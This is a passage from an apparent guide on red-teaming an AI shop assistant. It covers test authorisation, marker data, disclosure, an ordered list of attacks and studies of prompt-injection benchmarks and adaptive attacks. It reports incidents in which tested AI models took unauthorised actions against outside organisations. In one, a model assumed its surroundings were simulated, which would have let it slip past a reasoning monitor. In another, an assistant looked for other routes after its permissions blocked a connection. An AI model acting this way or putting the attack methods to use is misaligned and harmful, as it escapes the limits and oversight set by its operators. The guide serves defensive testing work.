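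A short rehearsal would probably not have exposed the fault either. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a trial of 100 runs has less than a 1% chance of producing an incident. Testing the network connection directly is much more reliable, because the connection is open in every run whether or not an agent uses it.

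Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also state the test's scope and use a monitor to end any run that goes outside it. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain after the test is designed.

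Irregular still defends controlled internet access for some tests, arguing that real attackers use the internet and a sealed test can be unrealistic. Anthropic also allows exceptions, but first wants to establish whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows why this check matters. Testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

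### Writing the authorisation

A written authorisation sets out what the hunters may do and gives everyone the same account of the test. Not having one can cause problems. Sabin quotes an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The shop's authorisation could be short.

| Matter to settle | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Targets in scope | The full copy, and two test customers on the live system |
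| Targets out of scope | Everything else, including real customers' orders and the open internet |
| Permitted actions | Sending emails and photos, and editing one unpublished help page, but no deleting and no overloading |
| Accounts | Named test accounts with an ordinary customer's permissions, which expire when the test ends |
| Third-party services | The payment company's test mode, except for the few real refunds allowed under spending, and the model supplier's permission if its terms require it |
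| Hours | Weekdays from 9 to 5, with an engineer on duty |
| Spending | £500 for running the model, and £20 of real refunds, paid to the shop's own card |
| Data handling | Invented records only; if a real one appears, hunters keep no copy and tell the owner |
| Who can stop the test | Any hunter, the owner or the engineer on duty, without asking anyone else |
| Signs that it must stop | A real customer's data, contact with an unlisted address, spending over the limit or a monitor that fails |

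The owner can authorise tests only of what the shop controls. Permission to test the assistant does not cover the payment company's servers, even if the assistant can reach them. Limits on hours and spending matter more when an agent does the testing, because it can continue after people go home. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Any agent that takes part in the test also needs to be told the limits. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the agent turns out to have access, whereas the false claim would leave it with no rule to follow.

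Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that an exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline. In the shop's copy, a broken refund tool could likewise lead the assistant to email someone outside for help. Anthropic's request conflicts with Irregular's established practice of sometimes setting impossible tasks and scoring the techniques a model tries.

Written limits need technical enforcement. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for testing highly capable agents, which they call "super intelligence" agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices, which include a strict allowlist of the only addresses the system may contact and a gateway that monitors the traffic. If an agent leaves its limits, the operator should shut down that run automatically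 and pause similar agents. Before restarting, the operator should check that the monitors, logs, allowlist and shutdown mechanism all work.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, although NSA (2026) urges everyone who uses these systems to adopt the practices. A shop does not need to follow the recommendation to preserve a model's weights, but it can use an allowlist.

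The criteria for stopping a test should depend on what the agent does rather than how it explains itself. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the incidents, the new ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that affected 15 systems, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

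### Test accounts and marker data

The hunters can prove the address leak without seeing a real customer's address. They create two test customers, Ada and Ben, and give Ben an invented address that appears nowhere else in the shop's records. Then, as Ada, they ask the assistant about Ben's order. If the reply contains Ben's address, one customer can obtain another's details.

The invented address is marker data, a unique piece of false information that shows where a leak came from. Hunters should use a different marker in each place, for example one in the delivery instructions, another in the customer note and a third in a staff-only help page. If Ada receives the marker from the customer note, the hunters know which component to examine.

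On the live system, Ada should ask for Ben's order by its number, because a request for "recent orders" might return ten real customers' orders along with Ben's marker. Her account also needs ordinary permissions, because an administrator's account could reveal data that no customer could reach.

The absence of a marker is weaker evidence, because a model may paraphrase a full address as "a flat near the station", which a search for the exact words will miss. Adding an order number helps, since the model is more likely to copy it exactly, as does having a person read some of the replies. A marker that is obviously a test string can also give misleading results, because the model or a filter may treat it differently from a real address.

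Realistic markers have the opposite risk, which is that they can match something real, as Irregular's company name did. The hunters can avoid this in web and email addresses by using domain names that end in ".test" or ".example". Internet standards reserve these endings, so nobody can register a matching domain.

Markers can also serve as alarms. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise placing "canaries" where an agent should never go. The shop could add a fake customer record that no test requires. If an agent opens it, the agent has left its scope and the engineer should stop the run, even if nothing has leaked.

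### Reporting a flaw in a supplier's product

Some of the weaknesses hunters find will be in products the shop bought. The hunters should first establish which component is at fault, because that determines who can repair it. If planted text changes the assistant's behaviour only when it arrives through the help pages, the shop should examine its own search. If the text has the same effect on the model alone, the hunters should tell the model's supplier. They should report a flaw in the image library to its maintainers.

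The first report should go privately to the supplier's security contact. It should include the version, the conditions, the consequence and enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Meanwhile, the shop can protect itself, for instance by refusing photos until it has a repaired library.

Researchers and suppliers usually publish details of a flaw after the supplier has released a repair, as Permiso and Microsoft did with the Copilot flaw. Some suppliers never reply, so researchers often set a deadline at the start, commonly 90 days for conventional software. With models, however, waiting for a complete repair could mean never publishing, if David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. A better time to publish is when users can protect themselves, either because the supplier has reduced the risk or because they can remove a permission that makes the flaw dangerous.

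A published finding should leave out working attack text, harmful output, passwords, personal data and the names of affected organisations that have not agreed to appear. It should still include the type of attack, the affected versions, the conditions, the number of attempts and the repair. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode, however, published harmful output from Meta's Llama Scout model word for word without contacting Meta first, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*.

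Redacting or withholding evidence makes a finding harder to check. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript but withheld others to protect the organisations involved. It then agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff. A smaller company could also ask an outside reviewer to examine evidence it can't publish.

If a test reaches an outside organisation, the tester should tell that organisation immediately, whether or not it plans to publish the incident. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Google also contacted the companies its model had entered but decided that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

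The public therefore learned about one supplier's fault from four companies over seven weeks. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. In early August, it declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, and later said it had timed its own account to follow its customers' statements. A contract can settle in advance who will notify whom, and the National Law Review recommends checking supplier agreements for such terms.

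Under the October guidance, organisations should also notify third parties whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. Its definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed, which excludes those caused by a prompt injection. If a hunter's planted text made the shop's assistant email a real customer's address to a stranger, the event would fall outside the definition, but the shop should still tell the customer.

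## Choosing attacks, from simple to advanced

With a ranked list of harms and a safe place to test, hunters can start choosing attacks. Most harms have several possible routes. A stranger might get a customer's address out of the shop's assistant through a missing check in the order lookup, by simply asking for it, by planting text in an email, or with an input that a program has refined over thousands of attempts. The costs of these attacks differ enormously, so hunters should usually try them in this order:

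1. Conventional flaws. Hunters can check for many of them in minutes, the answer is usually the same each time, and an unrepaired flaw can distort every later result.
2. Plain requests and ordinary misuse. Any customer can try these, and the results give a baseline for judging trickier attacks.
3. Indirect prompt injection through each source on the map. This takes more preparation, and the effect can differ from source to source.
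4. Chains across components. Hunters can build these once they know which single steps work.
5. Computed attacks, in which a program searches for an input that works. They usually cost the most, and their results are the hardest to interpret.

Hunters use the ranking of harms to decide where to spend their time, and for each harm they try simple attacks before advanced ones. If the shop's order lookup gives addresses to anyone, an attacker doesn't need a more advanced method to get them. After the shop repairs the lookup, the hunters try the attacks that a working lookup should stop.

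### Conventional flaws

One of Microsoft's operations targeted an application that used generative AI to process video. The application contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video library. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to places the outsider can't reach directly. An attacker who uploaded a specially made video could have reached internal resources and gained extra privileges. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the application's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The isolation will probably help more in the long run, because it also limits the damage from later flaws in the library.

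Model training could not have removed this flaw. The same is true of another case they cite, in which researchers reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing token lengths. Only a more secure way of transmitting the data could fix that.

Conventional flaws also turn up in small convenience features. Some customer-service chatbots will email a transcript of the conversation to an address the user supplies. Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, found that some of these features did not properly check who was asking. He could forge the sender's address on an email and pass for a genuine customer. By adding a simple instruction in the chat, he got a chatbot to send what amounted to a phishing email from the company's own address. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026)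 reports that De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 from a few weekends of testing chatbots, without using an automated scanner.

A forged sender could also defeat the obvious repair for the shop's address leak, which is to make the order lookup check that the sender owns the order. If the shop identifies customers by the "from" line of their emails, a stranger may be able to forge that line. Hunters should therefore find out how the assistant identifies the sender, as well as whether it checks that the sender owns the order.

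Leaving such a flaw in place would also make later tests hard to interpret. Suppose the hunters plant text in an email and the assistant replies with Ben's address. If the lookup is open to everyone, they can't tell whether the planted text got the assistant to bypass a control or just to look up something anyone could have requested.

### Plain requests and ordinary misuse

The next tests need no hidden text and little technical skill. The hunter asks for something the assistant should refuse and checks whether it refuses.

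In May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Meta had begun rolling out the assistant in March, and it could change the email address on an account and help reset the password. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, attackers asked it to attach a new address to someone else's account, and it sent the confirmation code to that new address. The attackers never had to prove that they owned the account, as The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta’s own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) points out. They took over the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, among others. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy; two of them were reportedly worth more than $1 million combined.

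The wave of high-profile takeovers began on 29 May, and Meta disabled the vulnerable functions that evening. The weakness had apparently existed for several months, according to Telegram messages that 404 Media reviewed and Tangermann (2026) cites in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*. SC Media's *Meta AI customer support tricked into forwarding password reset codes* reports that Meta said it had fixed the flaw and that no systems were breached. That may be true of Meta's servers, but people still lost their accounts.

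This fits the definition of a conventional flaw better than that of a prompt injection, because changing an email address was part of the assistant's job and nobody had to override its instructions. The system lacked a mandatory check outside the model, such as a confirmation sent to the old address. A web form without that check would have had the same weakness. The label affects the repair, since training the assistant to be more suspicious would not have added the check. The Decoder and The Indian Express both call the attack a prompt injection, though The Decoder also identifies the missing check and passes on the more exact description "confused deputy", meaning a helper with more authority than the person giving it orders.

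Ordinary misuse can also cost money without defeating any security control. In *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, a Czech article about company chatbots, Brejlová notes that people can use simple customer-service bots instead of paid AI services. The company would then pay for the answers. To test the shop's assistant, a hunter could ask it for a school essay, tell it that three parcels in a row never arrived, and ask about returning an opened item.

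Hunters should record how often these plain requests succeed. If the assistant pays one in five unsupported refund claims when a customer just asks, an elaborate injection that also succeeds one time in five has not improved the success rate.

### Indirect injection through each source

The hunters now start planting text in the sources on the map, one source at a time, because a model can treat the same request differently depending on how it arrives.

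Microsoft's testers requested illegal content from a model that accepted both images and text. The model usually refused when they typed the request, but often complied when they placed it on top of an image, producing content that could help someone commit a crime. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the weakness to insufficient safety training and report no repair. Plausible repairs would be to train the model to refuse such requests in images, or to extract the text from each image and run it through the filter for typed text.

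In that operation the user was the attacker, but a scammer could exploit a similar gap by hiding text in a picture that someone else's assistant will read. The shop's assistant opens customers' photos, so hunters can't assume that a good result on email text also applies to attached photos.

Hunters can start with little effort by planting a harmless instruction in each source, such as a request to include a marker word in the reply. Where the marker word appears, they can then test for a real harm. Where it doesn't, they can vary the instruction's wording and length, since Copilot didn't follow Permiso's blunt message but sometimes followed a longer, more natural one.

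Some sources take longer to test. To test the customer notes, a hunter must send one email that gets text into a note, then a later one to see whether the assistant acts on that text.

### Chains across components

A weakness may do little harm until an attacker combines it with others. In one of Microsoft's operations, the testers first used prompt injections to identify the application's internal functions. They wrote the injections in a low-resource language, which has relatively little text available for training. They then planted text that led the application to write a script calling those functions. Finally, they ran the script, which extracted private user data.

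The attack worked because the application revealed its functions, accepted planted text as instructions, and let generated code reach private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a repair, but changing any one of these three behaviors should have broken the chain. Writing a chain down link by link helps the owner choose the easiest link to break.

A chain doesn't have to be technically demanding for the attacker. A security team writing on Mondaq, a site for legal and business commentary, described testing a consumer assistant through its ordinary chat window. The assistant ran commands in its own computing environment. When its permissions blocked an outside connection, it tried several other routes unprompted, and the team eventually gained full control of that environment. The assistant's safety rules were ordinary text that its own account could edit, so the testers deleted them.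 They then had it write an email containing a hidden injection for a second user's agent, to show how an attack could spread.

This case shows why hunters should watch what an agent does after a refusal, since this one tried to get around the limits on its permissions. It doesn't show how common such failures are. The team sells this kind of assessment, and its account does not name the product or give the number of attempts.

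In the shop, a dishonest customer could put text in the delivery instructions, and the assistant might copy it into the customer's note. Weeks later, the note might distort the summary that staff read before approving a large refund. Hunters should test each step separately, then run the whole sequence on the full copy to check that each step leads to the next.

### How computed attacks work, and who uses them

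The best-known computed attacks use gradients. A gradient is a set of numbers showing how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. Suppose a detector gives a web page x a suspicion score s(x). An attacker who knows the gradient ∇s(x) can replace x with x − η∇s(x), where η is the step size, and repeat this until the score is low enough. The changes may be too small for a person to notice.

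Text needs a variation on this method, because a word can't change slightly. The program uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The resulting text often looks like gibberish.

Calculating gradients requires access to the model's weights, which most commercial suppliers don't give. An attacker can instead use an open-weight model to compute an input that may also work on the target. Another option is a program that repeatedly writes an attack, reads the application's reply and revises the attack.

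Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to prioritize simple techniques. In their operations, basic methods often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. Gradient methods also need a lot of computing power and target only the model, one component of the application. They also observe that, outside Microsoft, handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than those generated by algorithms.

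They also cite an older study, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), whose title has become something of a slogan. The researchers, from universities and industry, first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector, which real customers were using.

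In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which it passed to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. They examined 100 suspected evasive pages by hand and found that the attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as cropping, blurring or stretching a company's logo, covering part of the page, or misspelling words. They noted that these techniques had been known for decades and could still get past a modern detector.

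The study is good evidence that simple tricks worked, but weaker evidence that attackers did not use gradients. The researchers found no sign of gradient attacks, but wrote that "we cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample may also have missed such attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of the same general kind, which sent pages to analysts only when its confidence was in the middle range and treated pages below that range as harmless. If the 2022 detector worked in the same way, a very successful gradient attack would have made it treat the page as harmless, keeping the page out of the sample.

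Draganovic and colleagues also tested whether phishing pages that evaded a detector could fool people. They showed some of these pages to 126 participants who didn't know the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, although others were easy to recognise.

The effort an attack takes helps to explain why attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so saving queries may have taken the winners more time. A criminal would care about that time, but none of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed counted the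 human effort an attack takes.

All this evidence dates from four months before the release of ChatGPT, when applications built on language models were not yet widely used. The target was a detector of fake web pages, which doesn't use tools or follow instructions.

### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses on the public web, mostly from an October 2025 archive, and confirmed 15,387 prompt injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and nearly all the injections directly told the model to abandon its task for another.

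The most common kind of these tried to make an AI system produce rubbish, and thousands of others tried to stop AI systems from copying a site's content or to expose bots posing as people. Only 13 sought secrets or hidden prompts, but customer-support agents were among their main targets, so the shop has some reason to care about them.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when they received a web page as plain text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

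In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote businesses. A few injections were designed to steal data, but Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections still increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because AI systems have become more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

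Both searches started from known phrases, as did a smaller one behind Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963 phrases. An injection written to look like routine business might not match any known phrase, and web archives don't include private email. So although the searches show that crude attacks are common, we can't conclude from them that subtle attacks are rare.

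### When advanced attacks earn their cost

Attackers use simple methods because they work. Once a company repairs the weaknesses these methods exploit, attackers who still want to get in have a reason to try harder. The people who hijacked Instagram accounts wanted usernames worth large sums, and they didn't need an advanced attack. The usernames were still valuable after Meta's repair, so the next attacker could justify spending more.

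Simple tests alone can create false confidence. Suppose an application obeys planted text 1% of the time, and hunters try 54 common templates once each. If the attempts are independent, the hunters have a 58% chance of seeing no successes. A scammer whose text the application reads 10,000 times would still expect about 100.

More repetitions would correct that error, but they wouldn't help if the templates were out of date. Developers have probably trained their models to resist the best-known phrases, so a good result may show only that the model recognises them. Some published defences looked strong on fixed tests, but researchers broke them with attacks designed for each one.

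One good reason to pay for advanced tests is that a single successful attack would be intolerable, as it could be for an agent that can transfer large sums or release patient records. A £100 refund wouldn't justify much computing on its own, but an attacker may be able to reuse one successful input on many orders, or on other shops with the same assistant. Hunters should compare the cost of the attack with everything it could earn the attacker.

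Another reason to use advanced attacks is that the application depends on a defence described as robust. If a supplier says its filter stops nearly all injections, hunters need attacks designed for that filter to test the claim. Otherwise they may be repeating the examples the supplier used to build it.

Finally, some applications attract attackers with time and money. If an application uses a model that anyone can download, these attackers can compute inputs in private, without leaving anything in the company's logs, whereas attacking a closed model may take many queries. Drawing on documented attacks, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a typical attacker who begins by finding a way to query the model without limit. The shop can make this harder by limiting how many emails the assistant answers from one sender, though an attacker could use several addresses.

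The results of advanced attacks can be misleading. A computed attack may fail because the application is secure or because the search for the attack was poor. If one succeeds against the model alone, the application's other controls might still stop it. A team that spent its whole budget on such attacks could also miss a simple flaw, such as an order lookup that gives addresses to anyone who asks. For most applications, it makes sense to spend most of the budget on simple attacks and the rest on advanced ones. The report should state which advanced attacks the team did not try.

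### Ten tester days for the shop

Suppose the shop pays for ten tester days, which could mean two people for a week. One reasonable way to divide them is:

| Attacks | Days | What the hunters test |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional flaws | 2 | The image library's version, exposed passwords and keys, how the assistant identifies a sender, whether the order lookup checks ownership, and whether refunds have a limit per customer |
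| Plain requests and misuse | 2 | Requests for another customer's order, repeated claims for missing parcels, questions about returns, questions about the assistant's own tools and rules, and unrelated work |
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 | Half a day each on email text, photos, help-page posts, delivery instructions, customer notes and the refund tool's description |
| Chains | 2 | Delivery instructions that reach a customer note and then a staff summary, and a forged sender who has someone else's order details sent to an outside address |
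| Computed attacks | 1 | An automated search for planted text that makes a false claim look sound in the staff summary |

The first four days need no prompt injection, yet they cover the two harms at the top of the shop's ranking. The hunters would spend the day of computed attacks on the staff summary because large refunds depend on it. The shop's model belongs to a supplier, so they would search by trial and error instead of calculating gradients. They would use the partial replica and stop at the £500 limit for running the model.

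Some of these tests go beyond the shop's written authorisation, so the owner would have to add the replica, the delivery instructions and the tool description to it before the hunters start.

The division of time should change with the results. If the hunters find on the first morning that the lookup gives out any customer's address, they should tell the owner at once and continue with tests that don't depend on the lookup. If they finish the first four days' work early and find little, they can spend the spare time on chains and computed attacks. If the shop has bought an injection filter and raised its automatic refund limit because it trusted the supplier's claims, one day of computed attacks is too little, and the hunters should begin them as soon as they have checked for conventional flaws.

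## Testing beyond fixed test sets

The supplier of the shop's model may offer a reassuring score, such as planted text succeeding in only 2% of cases. Such a score usually comes from a static benchmark. It can help the shop choose between models, but it's much weaker evidence that the shop's own assistant is safe. In one US government study, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% when the testers developed new attacks for the model they were testing instead of reusing known ones.

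### What a static benchmark does well

Much of the research on prompt injection in agents uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a free test environment built mainly at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office suite, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank, each with made-up data and tools that an agent can call. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill, and an injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have written it, for example in an email or a file.

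Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The four settings together had 629 cases at launch. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a total of over 900.

Ordinary code scores each case by inspecting the simulated setting afterwards and checking, for instance, whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They also count how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, since an agent that refuses everything would be secure but useless.

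A fixed test set gives every model the same cases, so differences in scores don't depend on how well each tester performed. It is also good for catching regressions. If the shop's assistant resisted 600 of 629 cases last month and resists 540 after a model update, something has probably got worse, even if nobody knows how either number relates to real attacks. Rerunning the set doesn't require skilled testers, so the shop can do it after every change.

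*AgentDojo* says it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack, so the benchmark was designed to accept new attacks rather than stay fixed. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers who propose a defence test it against the attack text that came with the benchmark.

### Why a good score can mislead

The attacks in a static benchmark are already known. In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded in just under a quarter of cases against the best-performing agents. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model, with no added defence, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. Any filter added to that model would have appeared highly effective, even if it blocked nothing. The attacks are also generic. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that all five benchmarks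 it compared used template attacks not designed for the particular tasks.

Developers often build defences from examples of known attacks, so the defences also get fitted to those attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which sort prompts into safe and harmful, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The guard model that did best on the public prompts classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Fitting may not explain the whole gap, because the new prompts were also harder. The public prompts were openly harmful, whereas the new ones put harmful requests in a professional context, as an attacker also could.

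*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across defences, and the adaptive ones 41.8%. The gap was smaller on a Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points.

No public benchmark contains the application's own tools and data, such as the shop's refund tool or its delivery-instructions box. This affects even the comparison between models. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models through AgentDojo twice with the same attack text, placing it in a tool's output in one run and in the tool's description in the other. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 ranked in the opposite order in the second run.

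For two of the models tested, the safer choice depended on where the attack entered. Attacks through tool output succeeded 8.8% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 54.9% on GPT-4.1, while attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 74.6% and 6.8% of the time. A shop that looked only at the tool output score would choose Gemini and miss its weakness to the other attack. Most models differed far less between the two entry points, and adding the second raised the highest measured rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The shop also has to consider who can write to each entry point, since anyone can email the assistant but only a supplier can change the refund tool's description.

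An attack's success also depends on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how far each one lets outside content decide what the agent does. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said. For the two more specific kinds of request, it succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases. The shop's assistant works out what to do from a stranger's email, which is closer to the first kind of request, so an average over all AgentDojo tasks could make it look safer than it is.

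Finally, a benchmark measures only harms that someone has already defined. Bullwinkel and colleagues use an example from Microsoft's testing to show how testers can explore a harm before anyone has a benchmark for it. The team suspected that a new model might be unusually persuasive, so they jailbroke it, gave it a scammer's objective and connected it to software that let it hold a spoken conversation. This produced a working demonstration of an automated scam caller.

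### The US government's study of agent hijacking

The 11% and 81% come from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute. It uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injections that make an agent take harmful actions. CAISI staff tested agents running on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was then one of the best models in AgentDojo at resisting such attacks.

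The staff first spent several days improving AgentDojo, fixing bugs and adding three kinds of attack that it lacked: getting the agent to run on the user's computer a program from an untrusted address, to send out the user's files in bulk, and to email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently succeeded at all three. Even a perfect score on the original AgentDojo would not have shown whether an agent could resist these attacks.

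They then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for this model. The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the office suite's user tasks and measured the results on tasks they had set aside. Against the same model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Because the team used held-out tasks, the increase can't be explained by attacks that exploited quirks of the tasks used to develop them.

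The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had developed them only for the office suite. CAISI took this as a sign that a real attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target.

For a closer look at the risk, CAISI compared five things an attacker might want the agent to do:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- download and run a malicious script
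- send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- look up everyone the user is meeting that day and send each of them a personalised phishing email
- email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals, and send the user a ransom demand

The average success rate was 57%, but the five rates varied widely. The malicious script had a high rate and was also one of the most dangerous attacks, because an attacker who can run a script on someone's computer can then do many other things. Stealing a large amount of data worked less often, but CAISI warned against ignoring it because the damage would be severe. A harmless email counts as much towards the average as a ransom demand, so the average can fall while the most dangerous attack succeeds just as often.

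CAISI then tried each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A single-attempt score is therefore too optimistic for an application like the shop's, where a dishonest customer can send 25 emails for free.

The study covers one model, and CAISI doesn't report how long the red team worked or how many cases the 81% is based on. The result shows what specialists could do to a strong model from late 2024, but the percentage shouldn't be applied to current models.

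### A newer result from Google DeepMind

The closest newer result suggests that the best models have become much harder to hijack, but that persistent testers can still do it. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, argue that fixed attacks on simple agents had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. To test whether the problem was solved, they built 100 new scenarios and had 16 AI agents search for attacks. The agents could share notes, and each could try up to 20 attacks per scenario, so each scenario could face up to 320 attacks.

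The attacker's goal in each scenario was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous action. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash as tester, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as tester, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as tester, up to 320 attempts |
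|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |

A better tester, given about twice as many attempts, succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios. A team that had used only the weaker tester would have reported that the model resisted every attack.

The 34% can't be compared with CAISI's 81% to measure progress. Kurakin and colleagues counted a scenario as a success if any of up to 320 attempts worked, and they turned off the protections that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. Their harmless goals may also have been easier to achieve than theft.

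They also ran a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target and its outside protections switched on. An existing open-source attack program succeeded in 2 of the 80. Their own method succeeded in 6 within 25 attempts, using a weaker tester than Argon. Attacks on the same model therefore succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios in one test and 6 of 80 in another. A supplier could advertise either result, so a buyer needs to know how the supplier got it.

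### Twelve defences and the question of effort

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with fixed attacks or weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the success rates rose above 90%.

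One study attacked the defences using both programs and people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The researchers warn that these rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the study followed each defence's original test procedure and those procedures differed.

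One objection is that this overstates everyday risk, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. Few people who email a shop have that much or would use it to get a refund. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume a capable attacker who knows the design, so that a defence can't pass just because the tester was weak. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if someone could defeat it in 24 hours with a cluster of graphics processors. They accept that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks, and they don't examine how much less computing power strong attacks could use, leaving that to future work.

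The reply is a convincing answer to a developer who claims that a defence is robust. It doesn't help the shop much, because the shop needs to know what an attacker could achieve with plausible effort. Ma and colleagues tried to measure something closer to that. They call the unlimited test valuable but say it is neither reproducible nor scalable, because people often helped to generate the attacks. In their own test, a program had six rounds to improve each attack, and its only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded.

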